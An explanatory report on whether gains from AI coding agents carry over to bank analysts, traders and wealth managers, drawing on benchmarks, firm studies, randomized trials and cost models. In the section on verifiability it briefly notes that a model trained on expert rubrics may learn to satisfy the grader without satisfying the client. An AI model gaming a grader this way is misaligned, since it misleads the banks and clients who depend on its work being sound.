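# Whether the gains from coding agents transfer to analysts, traders and wealth managers in banks

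## Coding agents, the three bank jobs, and three meanings of transfer

A coding agent is an AI system that writes, runs and corrects code with little human help between steps. Coding agents have changed how programmers work, and many people in AI and in banking expect other office work to change too, starting with finance. The question here is whether the gains in software work will transfer, or carry over, to the work of analysts, traders and wealth managers in banks.

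"Gains" can mean that a model can do a task, that a worker or team gets more done with the model's help, or that somebody earns more money as a result. People easily mistake one of these claims for another, which causes most of the confusion about AI in banking.

### How a coding agent works

A coding agent is built around a language model, a program that takes in text and produces text. The model cannot open a file or run anything on its own. The harness is the software that gives the model tools, files and instructions and runs it in a loop. Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex are harnesses, and a user can change the model without changing the harness.

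*Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes the cycle. When a user types a request, the harness puts it into a prompt with standing instructions, a list of available tools and a description of the working folder, and sends the prompt to the model. The model replies with either a final message to the user or a tool call, such as a command that lists the files in a folder. If the reply is a tool call, the harness runs the command, adds the output to the end of the prompt and sends the whole prompt back. This repeats until a reply contains no tool call, which can take hundreds of rounds. Each round adds text, and a model can take in only a limited amount at once (its context window), so the harness occasionally replaces the record with a shorter summary, which can omit details from early in the job.

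Anthropic's *How Claude Code works* gives the example of an agent asked to "fix the failing tests". A test here is a small program that runs part of the software and compares the result with the right answer. The agent runs the tests to see which ones fail, reads the error output, finds and reads the relevant files, edits the code and runs the tests again. If something still fails, it uses the new error message in its next attempt. The agent then hands the work back to the person, who checks it and writes the next request. Anthropic's *Getting started with loops* adds that an agent can check its own work more easily when the checks are more quantitative.

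Other kinds of agent choose from a fixed set of tools. *Can Coding Agents Be General Agents?* (Ivanov, Rana and Prabhakaran, 2026) gives the example of a simple banking agent with four tools: read a balance, withdraw, deposit and transfer. The developers who wrote those tools also built in the safeguards. A coding agent writes its own scripts, so it isn't confined to software projects. If someone asks for a spreadsheet, it can write a program that creates one.

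This is a roundabout way to use Excel. *BankerToolBench* (Lau, Dücker and colleagues, 2026), a test of agents on investment-banking work, warns the agents that one common programming library writes formulas into cells without calculating them. To see the results, an agent must first run the workbook through a separate spreadsheet program.

The loop works so well in software because the results are verifiable, meaning that a computer can check them automatically and at little expense. Business systems give an agent much less feedback it can use to correct its mistakes. As Ivanov and colleagues point out, a wrong field name in a company's order system produces an error at once, while a purchase that breaks company policy or costs more than it needed to goes through without one.

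Researchers compare models using benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a scoring rule. SWE-bench, a standard benchmark for software, gives the agent a snapshot of a real project and a description of a bug. The agent succeeds if its fix passes the project's own tests.

A valuation or a slide deck has no such tests, so the scoring rule has to come from people. A rubric is a list of weighted pass-or-fail criteria, written by experts, for grading work that has no single right answer. Lau and colleagues had bankers weight each criterion as nice to have (1), minor (3), major (5) or critical (10). The score for a task is the share of the total weight that the work earns:

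Score = 100 × (sum of wᵢpᵢ) ÷ (sum of wᵢ)

Here wᵢ is the weight of criterion i, and pᵢ is 1 for a pass and 0 for a fail. With one criterion of each weight, work that fails only the critical one scores 100 × 9/19, or about 47. But the bankers' rubrics average 150 criteria per task, so a single fatal mistake may barely lower the score, and work with a high score can still be unusable.

Developers can also use scores to train models. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts tasks and is adjusted towards the attempts that score well. For code, the score can come from tests. It can also come from a rubric, and Lau and colleagues tried this with the average rubric score as the only reward.

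### What analysts, traders and wealth managers do

"Analyst" covers two different jobs in a bank. A junior investment-banking analyst works on deals, and a research analyst studies companies and recommends investments. Official US descriptions don't clearly separate the two. O*NET OnLine, a public database of occupations, lists both evaluating securities and preparing "all materials for transactions or execution of deals" as tasks of financial and investment analysts. The occupation also extends well beyond banks. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Financial Analysts* counts roughly 377,200 people in it in 2025, with 24% in securities and investment firms and 12% in credit intermediation, the category that includes commercial banks.

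Investment banks advise companies on mergers and help them sell shares and bonds. Junior analysts do the calculations and prepare the documents, often in 100-hour weeks. In a survey by Lau and colleagues, bankers reported spending more than half of their week executing deals and preparing pitches for new ones. Analysts work from company filings, market data and the data room, a store of documents for a particular deal. In one of the benchmark's tasks, a vice-president wants a model of Raytheon buying General Dynamics at a 20% premium, with 60% of the price paid in new shares, to see whether Raytheon's earnings per share would rise or fall. The workbook needs a combined balance sheet, three drop-down switches (for tax, debt and accounting treatment) and a five-by-five table that shows how the result changes with the premium and the mix of shares and cash.

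The research analyst also works largely in spreadsheets, but produces an opinion. According to the Bureau of Labor Statistics, financial analysts examine a company's financial statements to judge its value and prospects, meet its officials, write reports and decide how to rate its securities. Some of the information behind a rating comes from conversations and doesn't appear in any filing.

Traders buy and sell for clients and for the bank itself. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Securities, Commodities, and Financial Services Sales Agents* describes trading as "a split-second decisionmaking process" in which slight changes in price can decide whether a trade is profitable. O*NET OnLine's *Securities, Commodities, and Financial Services Sales Agents* includes among the tasks making bids and offers, watching markets and positions, devising hedges (trades that offset a risk), negotiating prices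 and keeping accurate records. In the O*NET profile, 78% of workers reported constant contact with others and 58% reported making decisions every day. These figures are only a rough guide to a trading desk, because the official category also includes brokers and personal bankers.

Wealth managers appear in the statistics as personal financial advisors. O*NET OnLine's *Personal Financial Advisors* rates the importance of their tasks out of 100. Interviewing clients about their circumstances and analysing what they report tie for first at 91, and answering clients' questions gets 89. Recruiting and keeping clients gets only 63, although the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Personal Financial Advisors* notes that many advisors spend a lot of time marketing their services.

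ThinkAdvisor's *Kitces* (2019) reports a Kitces Research survey of nearly 1,050 advisers. The average adviser spent close to 9 hours a week in client meetings, about 5.5 preparing for them, more than 6.5 on planning, investment and other analysis, and 6 on follow-up tasks. Client meetings also take the most time in a newer study by FUSE Research Network, which divides the week differently. InvestmentNews' *How does your schedule stack up against a typical advisor?* (2025) reports that the typical adviser in that study spends 22% of their time on client meetings, 18% on client service and 15% on investment management.

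Sorted by kind of work, the tasks look roughly like this:

| Job | Gathering data | Building spreadsheets and documents | Deciding under uncertainty | Dealing with clients and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Junior investment-banking analyst | Filings, market data, data-room files | Valuation and merger models, pitch slides | Forecast assumptions, choice of comparable companies | Revisions for senior bankers, work with lawyers and accountants |
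| Research analyst | Financial statements, industry news, interviews | Forecast models, written reports | Ratings and recommendations | Meetings with company officials, presentations |
| Trader | Prices, news, current positions | Trade records, position reports | What to trade, when and at what price | Negotiating prices, informing clients |
| Wealth manager | Clients' income, tax, insurance and goals | Financial plans, performance reports | Which investments suit the client | Interviews, regular reviews, finding clients |

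The official lists do not use these columns, and some tasks fit more than one. For example, choosing which companies to compare with a target is a judgement, but the result is a few rows in a workbook. A wealth manager gathers much of the data by talking to someone. Still, the columns separate work that a coding agent's loop can clearly handle from work that it handles less easily. Data and documents are mostly files, which the loop can read and write. A trading decision is judged later, by its result in the market, which depends a good deal on luck. An agent can prepare the notes for a client meeting, but the meeting depends on trust between two people.

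### From ability to productivity to money

Transfer of ability means that a model, or an agent built around it, can do the bank's task to the bank's standard. Transfer of productivity means that workers and teams produce more or better work in the same time. Transfer of money means that the bank, its staff or the company selling the AI earns more, or that the bank's clients pay lower fees. Each depends partly on the one before it, and transfer can fail at any of the three stages.

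Suppose a vice-president asks an analyst at eight in the evening for a valuation of a company the bank hopes to win as a client. The analyst passes the request to an agent and goes home. By seven the next morning, the agent has produced a finished workbook.

An agent that can value a company has to get the formulas right and also choose assumptions that a senior banker would defend to a client. A common way to value a company is to forecast the cash it will produce and convert each future amount to its worth today. If the cash grows at a steady rate g forever, the value is V = C ÷ (r − g), where C is next year's cash and r is the yearly rate at which future money loses worth. With cash of $100 million, r at 9% and g at 3%, the company is worth about $1.67 billion. Raising g to 4% increases the value by a fifth, to $2 billion, and the spreadsheet calculates both versions without an error message.

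Even if the agent builds the model correctly, the analyst doesn't know that without checking it. Lau and colleagues warn that an agent's work can look plausible but contain subtle errors that only meticulous expert review would catch, and that keeping a person in the loop requires extra coordination. The benchmark's tasks took human bankers five hours on average. If checking the overnight model takes four, the agent has saved one hour in a week that may run to 100, so its ability has transferred with little gain in productivity.

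A larger saving can also get stuck at the analyst's desk. If the pitch has to wait two days for the vice-president's comments anyway, it goes out no sooner than before. Pass-through is the part of a gain on single tasks that shows up in the output of the whole team or firm, and here it is close to zero. (The analyst may get some sleep, which is worth something, but not to the bank's revenue.)

Suppose the checking is quick, the vice-president is quick too, and the team sends out twice as many pitches. Productivity has risen, but revenue may not, because the bank earns most of its advisory fees when deals go through, and rival banks can buy similar agents and pitch for the same mergers. A client who knows that the model took one night to build may also ask for a lower fee. The bankers who built the benchmark were more hopeful. They told Lau and colleagues that handing this work to agents would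 speed up deals and free time to bring in more of them. Alternatively, the bank could keep its output the same and hire fewer analysts, which would raise profit but hurt the people it would otherwise have hired.

A model can fail a demanding benchmark and still raise productivity. For example, a workbook that is half right may save hours if its mistakes are easy to find.

Different kinds of evidence bear on different links in the chain. Exposure estimates come before the first link, because they measure the share of a job's tasks that AI could do or speed up, whether or not anyone uses it for them. Records of use show which tasks people bring to AI, but not what they gain. Training experiments and benchmarks bear on ability. The best evidence on productivity comes from experiments that give AI to some workers but not others, and from field studies that follow whole teams. Banks' own reports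 are also mostly about productivity, often measured in hours saved, but the bank picks the measure and decides what to publish. Only revenue, profit, pay and job numbers bear directly on money, and these also depend on interest rates and the number of mergers that year.

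## What coding agents have gained in software work

Coding agents have raised the amount of code that programmers write by far more than the amount of software that companies finish. The size of the gain that might transfer to banks therefore depends on where in the process someone measures it. Estimates in 2026 research range from a seventeenfold increase in lines of code, among programmers who adopted every kind of AI tool, to no detectable increase in finished work across whole companies.

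### What the models can do now

SWE-bench checks only whether a fix passes a project's tests, but the project's maintainers, the programmers who decide which changes go in, might still refuse a fix that passes. FrontierCode, a benchmark from the coding company Cognition, is meant to address this. Cognition's *Introducing FrontierCode* describes the first version, which had 150 tasks. More than 20 maintainers of open-source (publicly available) projects took part, and each task took 40 hours of work to prepare. A solution with even one "blocker", a problem that would make a maintainer reject it, fails the whole task, whereas on the banking rubrics a fatal mistake may lose the agent only a few points.

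Epoch AI's *FrontierCode 1.1* describes how that version of the benchmark tested coding agents. The agent worked alone on one open issue in a copy of a real project. Hidden tests and a maintainer's rubric then checked whether the fix worked, whether it broke anything else and whether it followed the project's conventions. Cognition launched the current version in October 2026 with *FrontierCode 2.0*. A month later, Claude Fable 5.2 scored 49.1% on it, the best result in the comparison Anthropic published in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026). An agent at that level is very useful, but someone still needs to review its code.

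Most of the evidence on productivity comes from weaker models. *November Inflection* (2026), an article on the programmer Martin Fowler's website, dates the turning point to November 2025, when Anthropic released its Opus 4.5 model. Even the newest data cover only a few months after that.

### More code, but little more finished software

*Artificial Intelligence in the Firm* (Chen and Stratton, 2026) provides the most direct evidence on whole companies. It uses records from Jellyfish, whose software tracks the activity of engineering teams. The records contain about 300 million work events at 718 firms between January 2021 and March 2026, and cover the work from the first edit to the finished feature.

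Programmers save their changes in small steps called commits and bundle them into a pull request to ask colleagues to review the code and merge it into the product. Many companies list their work in a tracker called Jira, where an "issue" is one piece of work and an "epic" is a whole project or feature. Chen and Stratton measured coding by lines of code, commits and pull requests, and finished output by resolved issues and epics.

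Chen and Stratton compared firms that adopted AI at different times, a method called staggered difference-in-differences. Suppose one firm adopts agents in March and another in September. If pull requests rise by 30% at the first firm over the summer and by 10% at the second, the 20-point difference is the estimated effect of agents. This works only if pull requests would otherwise have grown at the same rate at both firms. Chen and Stratton argue that they would have, because the time a firm needs for legal approval, security checks and pilots has little to do with how fast it is growing. That's plausible, but a firm that brings in agents may also reorganise its teams in the same month, and the method can't separate the effects of the two changes.

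AI assistants, which suggest code as a programmer types or answer questions in a chat window, had small effects. Lines of code rose 12%, commits 9% and pull requests 5%, and only the rise in commits was statistically significant. Agents had much larger effects, raising lines of code by 30%, commits by 20% and pull requests by 23%.

Firms completed slightly more issues and epics after adopting agents, but the increases were too small to distinguish from chance, and the estimates rule out an increase of more than 12%. Chen and Stratton also checked whether these counts missed extra work because each issue had become bigger. They used machine learning to predict how long each issue would take an engineer, and found no change in the average.

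These results fit a 10% gain as well as they fit no gain, and 10% more software from the same engineers would be worth a lot of money. The estimates average over everyone at a firm, including people who rarely open the tool, so keen users may gain more. Still, if the amount of code did rise by 30%, at most two-fifths of that increase reached the finished product.

A simpler comparison of firms gives a much larger number. Jellyfish reported in its own study that companies in the top quarter for AI adoption had twice the pull requests of low adopters. But the heaviest adopters may have been faster to begin with, and a simple comparison can't separate that from the effect of AI.

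### The review bottleneck

Chen and Stratton attribute much of the lost gain from agents to code review. After firms adopted agents, the same reviewers had more code to read. Reviews took longer, a larger share of changes needed revision and reviewers left more comments.

*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) examines one software company whose chief technology officer told engineers in June 2025 to use AI to double their merged pull requests within a year. Pull requests per active developer more than doubled, from 21.2 a month in early 2025 to 44.3 in April 2026. The study also compared each developer's output before and after adopting AI, using colleagues in the same month as a control. By this measure, AI multiplied output by about 1.5. The rest of the increase occurred among all developers at the same time and may or may not have come from AI.

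Developers' output rose by about 12% when they first used AI and kept growing as they used it more. The gain was 44% in repositories created since 2022 and a statistically insignificant 12% in older ones. The company had no limit on AI spending and plenty of new code, and He and colleagues treat their estimate as an upper bound. A large bank with decades-old systems would probably gain less.

The number of pull requests tripled while the number of reviewers grew by half, so each reviewer's load doubled. The company coped by giving much of the reviewing to AI too. The share of pull requests that got an automated review rose from about 19% to 84%, while the share that any human reviewed fell from 89% to 68%, and the share that got a written comment from a human reviewer fell from 39% to 21%. The company didn't have to undo a larger share of changes afterwards, but that figure wouldn't include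 defects that take months to appear. Spending on Claude Code rose from $42 to $856 per developer per month.

Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026), in *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, also found that gains shrank between writing code and releasing software. They studied more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code, and matched each developer who adopted a tool with a similarly active developer from a year earlier. Developers who adopted autocomplete, then agents that work alongside them, then agents that work alone, wrote about 17 times as many lines of code. Their commits (saved sets of changes) rose 180%, the number of projects they worked on rose 50%, and releases of finished software rose 30%.

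Demirer and colleagues explain the pattern in their model with an elasticity of substitution, which measures how easily one input can replace another. Extra code is useless without extra human effort if the elasticity is zero, but can replace that effort if it is high. They estimate 0.25, which is close to zero. In the four app marketplaces they studied, more new apps have appeared since mid-2025, but total use of new apps in their first three months has not risen. The extra apps may be poor, or people may be slow to find them. These figures exclude software that companies write for themselves, which is most of what a bank's engineers produce.

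### How much of the gain can get through

Simple arithmetic shows why a large gain in coding can become a small gain in output. Let s be the share of working time that goes into coding, and let coding become faster by a fraction g. A piece of work that used to take one hour now takes (1 − s) hours for everything else and s ÷ (1 + g) hours for the coding. Output per hour therefore rises by at most:

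1 ÷ ((1 − s) + s ÷ (1 + g)) − 1

Suppose coding takes up 40% of an hour's work (s = 0.4) and agents make it 30% faster (g = 0.3). These inputs are illustrative. The 0.4 is a round number, and the 0.3 is based on the 30% rise in lines of code, though writing more lines isn't quite the same as coding faster. The same work then takes 0.6 + 0.4 ÷ 1.3, or about 0.91 hours, so output rises by about 10%. That is only a third of the gain in coding speed, because the other 60% of the work gets no faster. It is also just under the 12% limit that Chen and Stratton found.

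| Share of time spent coding | Coding 30% faster | Coding twice as fast | Coding takes no time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 5% | 11% | 25% |
| 40% | 10% | 25% | 67% |
| 60% | 16% | 43% | 150% |

If coding takes 40% of a developer's time, even an agent that codes instantly raises output by only two-thirds. For a larger gain, the agent has to take over some of the developer's other work.

The formula gives a maximum because it assumes that the rest of the work takes no longer than before. Suppose review makes up 20% of the original hour and now takes 25% longer, because there is more code to read and more of it needs fixing. The overall gain then falls from 10% to about 4%, and it disappears if review takes 46% longer.

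Jellyfish suggests that engineers may spend the time they save on useful work that doesn't produce new features, such as extra testing or tidying old code. Companies may also be using AI for low-risk chores instead of the work that customers pay for.

### Trials that assigned AI at random

The firm and GitHub studies all observed people and companies that chose when to adopt AI. In a randomized trial, researchers assign AI use at random, so the enthusiasm or skill of early adopters can't explain the result. He et al. list several such trials, in which developers finished tasks 21% to 56% faster with AI.

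Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, found that experienced developers took 19% longer on tasks when they were allowed to use AI. The study, by METR, a research organisation that tests AI systems, gave 16 developers 246 tasks in mature projects they had worked on for an average of five years, and randomly chose the tasks on which they could use AI. The slowdown is weak evidence about today's agents, because the tools date from the first half of 2025, but the developers' misjudgement of it is still relevant. They had expected AI to make them 24% faster, and afterwards they still believed it had made them 20% faster. A bank that asks its staff how many hours AI has saved them could get an answer that is just as wrong.

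METR began a second trial in August 2025 with 57 developers and more than 800 tasks. METR (2026) reports that tasks took 18% less time with AI for the ten developers who had also been in the first trial, or about 22% more work per hour. For the 47 new developers, tasks took 4% less time. The uncertainty ranges for both estimates extend to a 9% slowdown.

METR calls these figures unreliable and thinks the true gain is probably larger. Some developers refused to take part because they didn't want to do half their work without AI. A cut in pay from $150 to $50 an hour probably also put people off. Between 30% and 50% of those surveyed said they had held back some tasks because they didn't want to do them without AI. One said he or she avoided tasks that would take two hours with AI but 20 without it, the kind where AI helps most. Others ran several agents at once and couldn't say how long any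 one task had taken.

Trials like these measure the effect on one person doing one task, so they miss later delays, such as finished code waiting a week for review. Company records include those delays, but researchers who use them have to assume that adopters and non-adopters would have followed the same trend if neither had adopted. The 22% and the 12% limit can therefore both be right.

### Jobs for programmers

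Chen and Stratton found no significant effect of agents on employment. Their estimates rule out a fall of more than 2.9% in a firm's total workforce. The estimate for engineers is much less precise and rules out only a fall of more than 13.8%, so the study could have missed a 10% cut in engineers.

*AI-Assisted Programming and Labor Demand* (Raymond and Dillon, 2026) studied hiring at 5,414 large firms and how it changed with the adoption of GitHub Copilot, a coding assistant. Firms found it easier to buy Copilot when their existing GitHub contract came up for review, and they had set the review dates before Copilot existed, so the timing was close to random. Among firms that adopted Copilot because of a review, quarterly hiring of technical staff fell by 29% after a year. Hiring of junior software engineers fell by about 40%, while hiring of experienced ones held steady. Hiring of other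 professionals, such as accountants, didn't change, so a general hiring freeze is an unlikely cause.

Departures didn't rise, and the number of technical staff stayed about the same. An average firm of 8,000 people hired about 39 technical workers a quarter instead of 55, a difference far too small to show up in total employment within a year. The data end in June 2025, before agents had spread widely, but they suggest that firms needing less routine work reduce hiring before they cut existing staff.

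### Banks' own engineers

Banks employ many programmers and use the same tools, but recent news from Goldman Sachs and JPMorgan is more about access and cost than output. American Banker's *#3 Marco Argenti gives Goldman Sachs coders an AI helper* (2026) reports that Goldman is piloting an autonomous software-engineering program. In November 2026, PYMNTS's *Goldman Benches Its Vibe Coders While BNY Lets Everyone Build* (2026) reported that Goldman had restricted Claude Code and GitHub's coding tools largely to engineers and quantitative specialists. Most of the bank's analysts and wealth managers therefore can't use these tools.

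JPMorgan has started to watch its spending, and said on a July earnings call that it was advising workers to think twice about their AI use, according to PYMNTS's *JPMorgan Wants Employees to Go Easy on AI Usage* (2026). The advice went to staff in general, so it doesn't show that the bank is disappointed with the gains in engineering.

In *Coding is over. Get over it* (2026), ριтєя мαяχ, a JPMorgan engineer with more than 15 years of experience who doesn't speak for the bank, writes that AI now codes "better and faster than me". The engineer also calls the costs high and doesn't know how anyone would measure the return, because a single engineer's output was hard to measure even before AI.

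## The argument that finance comes next, and the case against it

In February 2026 Marco Argenti, the chief information officer of Goldman Sachs, asked whether Anthropic's Claude models were good at coding because coding is special or because they have a general ability to reason through a problem step by step. He thinks the ability is general. In American Banker's *Goldman equips AI agents to do trade accounting, onboarding*, he says that the bank's programmers had used Claude for about two years, and that this "gave us the confidence" to trust it with tasks of its own. Goldman then spent six months working with Anthropic's engineers to build agents for accounting and client checks, according to The Star's *Goldman Sachs teams up with Anthropic to automate banking tasks* (2026).

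The full argument that finance comes next has four premises:

1. The ability that makes models good at code is general, so it also works on other problems that take many steps.
2. Office work already happens in software, so an agent that writes code can operate it.
3. Most office work repeats one cycle of reading, judging, writing and checking, and coding agents already go through that cycle.
4. The money and expertise that AI companies gain from coding pay for the move into the next fields.

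Argenti relies mainly on the first. *Claude Code is the Inflection Point* (O'Laughlin, Eliahou Ontiveros and Nanos, 2026), published by the research firm SemiAnalysis, gives the fullest statement of the other three. It calls coding a "beachhead" for AI in an information economy worth $15 trillion, with more than a billion workers. AI companies are acting on the same view. Anthropic launched Cowork, a version of Claude Code for general office tasks, in January 2026, and OpenAI followed with Frontier, a product for large companies. All of these people and companies stand to gain if the argument is right, including SemiAnalysis, which sells forecasts of the AI industry's growth.

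### Is the ability general?

The best-known reason for doubt comes from Andrej Karpathy, an AI researcher who co-founded OpenAI, who argues that models get good at what they can practise. In a post quoted by Willison (2025), he writes that practice requires a model to be able to restart from the same point and make many attempts, with each one scored automatically. Software meets all three conditions. Peake (2026), in *AI Came for the Coders. Understanding Why Tells Us Who’s Next*, cites a similar rule, researcher Jason Wei's "verifier's law", which holds that developers can train AI more easily on tasks whose results are easy to check.

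If that's right, a model's skill at coding may only reflect heavy training on code. Dubach, in *Karpathy's Software 3.0 Playbook*, reports a talk in which Karpathy gave the example of chess. OpenAI's models improved sharply at chess between GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, which Karpathy attributes to what the company put into the training. Willison also quotes Karpathy as saying that OpenAI's free voice mode fumbles very simple questions while its best paid coding agent can spend an hour restructuring an entire code base. That comparison is weaker evidence because the voice mode ran on a much older model.

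Some parts of bank work meet Karpathy's conditions better than others. An agent can build the same merger model a thousand times from the same filings, and a program can check that the balance sheet balances, but no program can check whether a senior banker would defend the model's growth rate.

Trading has a score, but a very noisy one. Traders often measure a strategy by its Sharpe ratio S, which is its average yearly return above a safe investment divided by the yearly volatility of that return. After n years, the usual test for telling skill from luck gives roughly:

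t = S × √n

Statisticians commonly want a t-statistic of at least 2 before they treat a strategy's returns as more than luck. A strategy with an annual Sharpe ratio of 0.5 needs 16 years of returns to reach that threshold, while a very fast strategy with a ratio of 3 needs about five months, so an agent could practise some kinds of trading much more easily than others. It could also practise on old market data, but the model's training data may include news from those years that gives away the outcomes. A wealth manager's client meeting is even harder to practise, because nobody can rerun it with the same client.

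The reply is that developers can create the missing scores by training models on experts' rubrics, as Lau and colleagues tried for investment banking. Experts can also build practice tasks for their own field. Karpathy agrees with this part. In Dubach's account, he thinks a company that builds a practice environment with checkable results can train a model that performs very well there, even in a field the big AI companies have ignored.

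This answers the objection better for spreadsheets and documents than for trades or meetings. A rubric can reward only what the experts thought to write down, and a model may learn to satisfy the grader without satisfying the client. But Dubach reports that Karpathy expects everything to be automatable eventually, with verifiability mainly setting the order. Much of the dispute is therefore about timing, which matters to a bank deciding how many graduates to hire next year. Experiments that train models on code and test them on other work provide more direct evidence than either side's reasoning.

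Results are also easier to check in some parts of a bank than in others. Indranil Bandyopadhyay, an analyst at the research firm Forrester, told American Banker that a program can check many of the results in trade accounting, for example by comparing a settlement amount with the ledger. Goldman's accounting agents could therefore succeed for the same reason that coding agents did, and their success would be weak evidence that agents can handle valuations or investment advice.

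### Work that already happens in software

*绝大部分“知识工作”都可以变成代码* ("Most 'knowledge work' can be turned into code"), an article from the Chinese financial news site 华尔街见闻, presents the view of the software engineer Thariq Shihipar. Shihipar uses Python scripts instead of Excel for personal accounts, and a code library to edit video. O'Laughlin and colleagues make the same point by suggesting we think of Claude Code as "Claude Computer".

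In *AI 商业化进入第二阶段的重要拐点出现了？* ("Has AI's commercialisation reached the turning point into its second stage?"), a columnist on the same Chinese site, 贝叶斯之美, describes how this could work. A lawyer has a data room with 300 contracts and needs to compare every change-of-control clause with the company's standard wording. The agent writes scripts to open the files, extract the clauses and list the exceptions, and the lawyer may never know that any code ran. A junior banker preparing for a merger does much the same search.

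The column also cites OpenAI figures on the growth of Codex inside companies. Between February and August 2026, weekly users grew 108-fold in legal departments, 41-fold in sales and only fivefold in engineering. Large multiples are easy to reach from a small base. If ten lawyers had used Codex in February, a 108-fold rise would add 1,070 people, while a fivefold rise from 100,000 engineers would add 400,000.

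Much office work does happen on computers. In *How Well Does Agent Development Reflect Real-World Work?*, Wang, Vijayvargiya and colleagues (2026) had a language model label the tasks in the official US job descriptions as digital or physical. It labelled 88% of management work and 70% of legal work as digital. But the hard part of a digital task may not be using the software. In an email to calm an angry client, for example, the hard part is deciding what to say.

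The agent may also lack the context it needs. A vice-president may know that a company's chairman would never sell to a certain rival, and that may not be in any file. Other facts are in files the agent must not open, because banks have to keep confidential deal information away from their research analysts and traders. A bank can solve much of the problem by giving an agent the same access as the employee it works for, but that doesn't cover things nobody wrote down. At Goldman, engineers sat with the bank's specialists and watched how they worked, which is slow and has to be repeated for each kind of job.

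### Reading, judging, writing and checking

O'Laughlin and colleagues describe office work as four steps: read unstructured information, think about it using knowledge of the field, write something structured, and verify it against standards. This fits a research analyst's week well, but it also fits almost any other desk job, so the description is less informative than it looks. The important questions are how long verification takes and who can do it.

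Programmers can find out whether code works in seconds or minutes. Haldar, in *Coding Agents Are Outliers*, points out that a marketing campaign may take months to show results, and the quality of legal advice may become clear only when a case ends years later. *Utility Barriers for AI Assistance in Knowledge Work* compares programmers with lawyers, who also write precise instructions in a peculiar language. When a coding agent refers to something that doesn't exist, the program fails and the agent tries again. A lawyer who cites a case that doesn't exist may be fined and lose the client's trust. To get the same feedback as a coding agent, a legal agent would have to stage a mock trial or phone a judge. Similarly, a banking agent can't try out a pitch on a chief executive and then take it back.

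Haldar also argues that most fields don't need agents that plan for themselves, and would do better with a fixed sequence of steps, with a model helping at some of them. Argenti disagrees, at least about bank operations. He told American Banker that if fixed rules could do the work, the bank wouldn't have thousands of people doing it. With hundreds of millions of transactions a day, even a 1% exception rate leaves too many exceptions to write a rule for each. Both could be right here, because Goldman's design keeps the rules for ordinary cases and uses the agent for exceptions.

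In *Some Simple Economics of AGI*, Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026) build a general theory on the gap between the cost of automating a task and the cost of verifying the result. Automation costs fall as computing gets cheaper, but verification costs depend on human time and fall much more slowly, if at all. They note that the first popular AI products were chat, images and short pieces of code, which people can check in seconds. In their theory, work that is cheap to automate but too expensive to verify is dangerous because competition pushes companies to use the results anyway. A 200-page summary of a data room would be a good candidate if it were due the next morning, leaving little time to check it.

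O'Laughlin and colleagues reply that human work is full of errors too, and that an agent's draft only has to be good enough to pass to the next person. That is the right comparison, but someone still has to spend time checking whether the draft is good enough.

### What checking costs

Huang, Xiao and Vishnoi (2026), in *Delegation and Verification under AI*, set out the costs in a mathematical model. If a worker hands a whole task to AI, the expected cost is the cost of running the AI, plus the cost of checking, plus the chance of finding an error times the cost of redoing the work. In hours, with the time spent writing instructions in place of the AI's running cost, delegation pays when:

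B + K + e × R < T

Here B is the time spent briefing the agent, K is the time spent checking its work, e is the chance that the check finds a serious error, R is the time needed to repair it, and T is the time the task would take without AI.

The average task in the bankers' benchmark takes five hours. Suppose that for such a task, briefing the agent takes half an hour and checking its draft takes an hour and a half. If half of the drafts contain a serious error that takes three hours to repair, the expected time is 0.5 + 1.5 + 0.5 × 3 = 3.5 hours, and delegation saves an hour and a half. If nine drafts in ten need a four-hour repair, it rises to 0.5 + 1.5 + 0.9 × 4 = 5.6 hours, which is longer than the analyst would take alone.

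The table gives the expected hours for other combinations, with briefing and checking still at two hours in total, and any figure under five hours is a saving.

| Chance of a serious error | 1-hour repair | 3-hour repair | 4-hour repair | 5-hour repair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 2.1 | 2.3 | 2.4 | 2.5 |
| 50% | 2.5 | 3.5 | 4.0 | 4.5 |
| 90% | 2.9 | 4.7 | 5.6 | 6.5 |

Even a very unreliable agent is worth using if its mistakes are quick to repair. If a repair takes four hours, delegation saves time on average as long as fewer than three drafts in four need one. But in the case that saves time, a good draft takes two hours in all and a bad one takes five, so an analyst with a deadline still has to set aside five hours.

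Better models reduce the chance of error. O'Laughlin and colleagues cite METR's finding that the length of task an agent can complete alone doubles every four to seven months. METR usually reports the length at which a model succeeds half the time, so a model with a five-hour "horizon" would have an error rate of about 50% on five-hour tasks, as in the first example. But METR measures this mostly on software and similar technical work, so a bank can't assume the same horizon for valuations.

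Checking doesn't necessarily get quicker as models improve. *A Visionary Look at Vibe Researching* (2026), which is about scientific research, argues that the tasks most worth delegating are also the hardest to verify. Someone who checks an agent's work has to reconstruct the understanding they would have gained by doing it themselves, and may end up thinking nearly as hard.

The formula also leaves out the errors that nobody catches. Huang and colleagues handle these with a second equation. If the AI gets a task right with probability a, the worker gets it right with probability w, and the worker catches a share c of the AI's errors and then redoes those tasks, the chance of a correct result is:

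a + (1 − a) × c × w

In the paper's example, the AI is right 65% of the time and the worker 75%. A worker who delegates without checking sees their success rate fall to 65%, while one who catches half of the AI's errors reaches 78%. The break-even catch rate is about 38%, and anyone below it produces worse work with AI than without it.

Their model also predicts that a small difference in skill at checking can switch a worker from doing everything by hand to delegating everything. Some workers will sensibly check very little, because their employer bears most of the loss from a mistake. This is theory, but it fits banks, where juniors do much of the work an agent could do and have the least practice at spotting errors in a financial model. Catalini and colleagues add that people learn to check by doing routine work, so a bank that automates that work may run short of good checkers later.

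Checking an agent's work also adds to the cost of using it. O'Laughlin and colleagues compare an office worker who costs $350 to $500 a day with an agent that costs $6 or $7, and estimate a return of 10 to 30 times the cost. At those wages, spending an hour and a half of an eight-hour day on checking costs about $66 to $94, at least nine times as much as the agent. Heavy users also pay far more than $7 a day for the agent itself. At the software company that He and colleagues studied, Claude Code cost about $40 per developer per working day.

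### Money, data and neglected fields

Part of the case for the fourth premise is that coding agents make the next products cheaper to build. According to O'Laughlin and colleagues, four engineers built Cowork in ten days, and Claude Code wrote most of it. Customers are also committing to these tools. The consulting firm Accenture agreed to train 30,000 of its staff on Claude, with financial services among the industries it will focus on.

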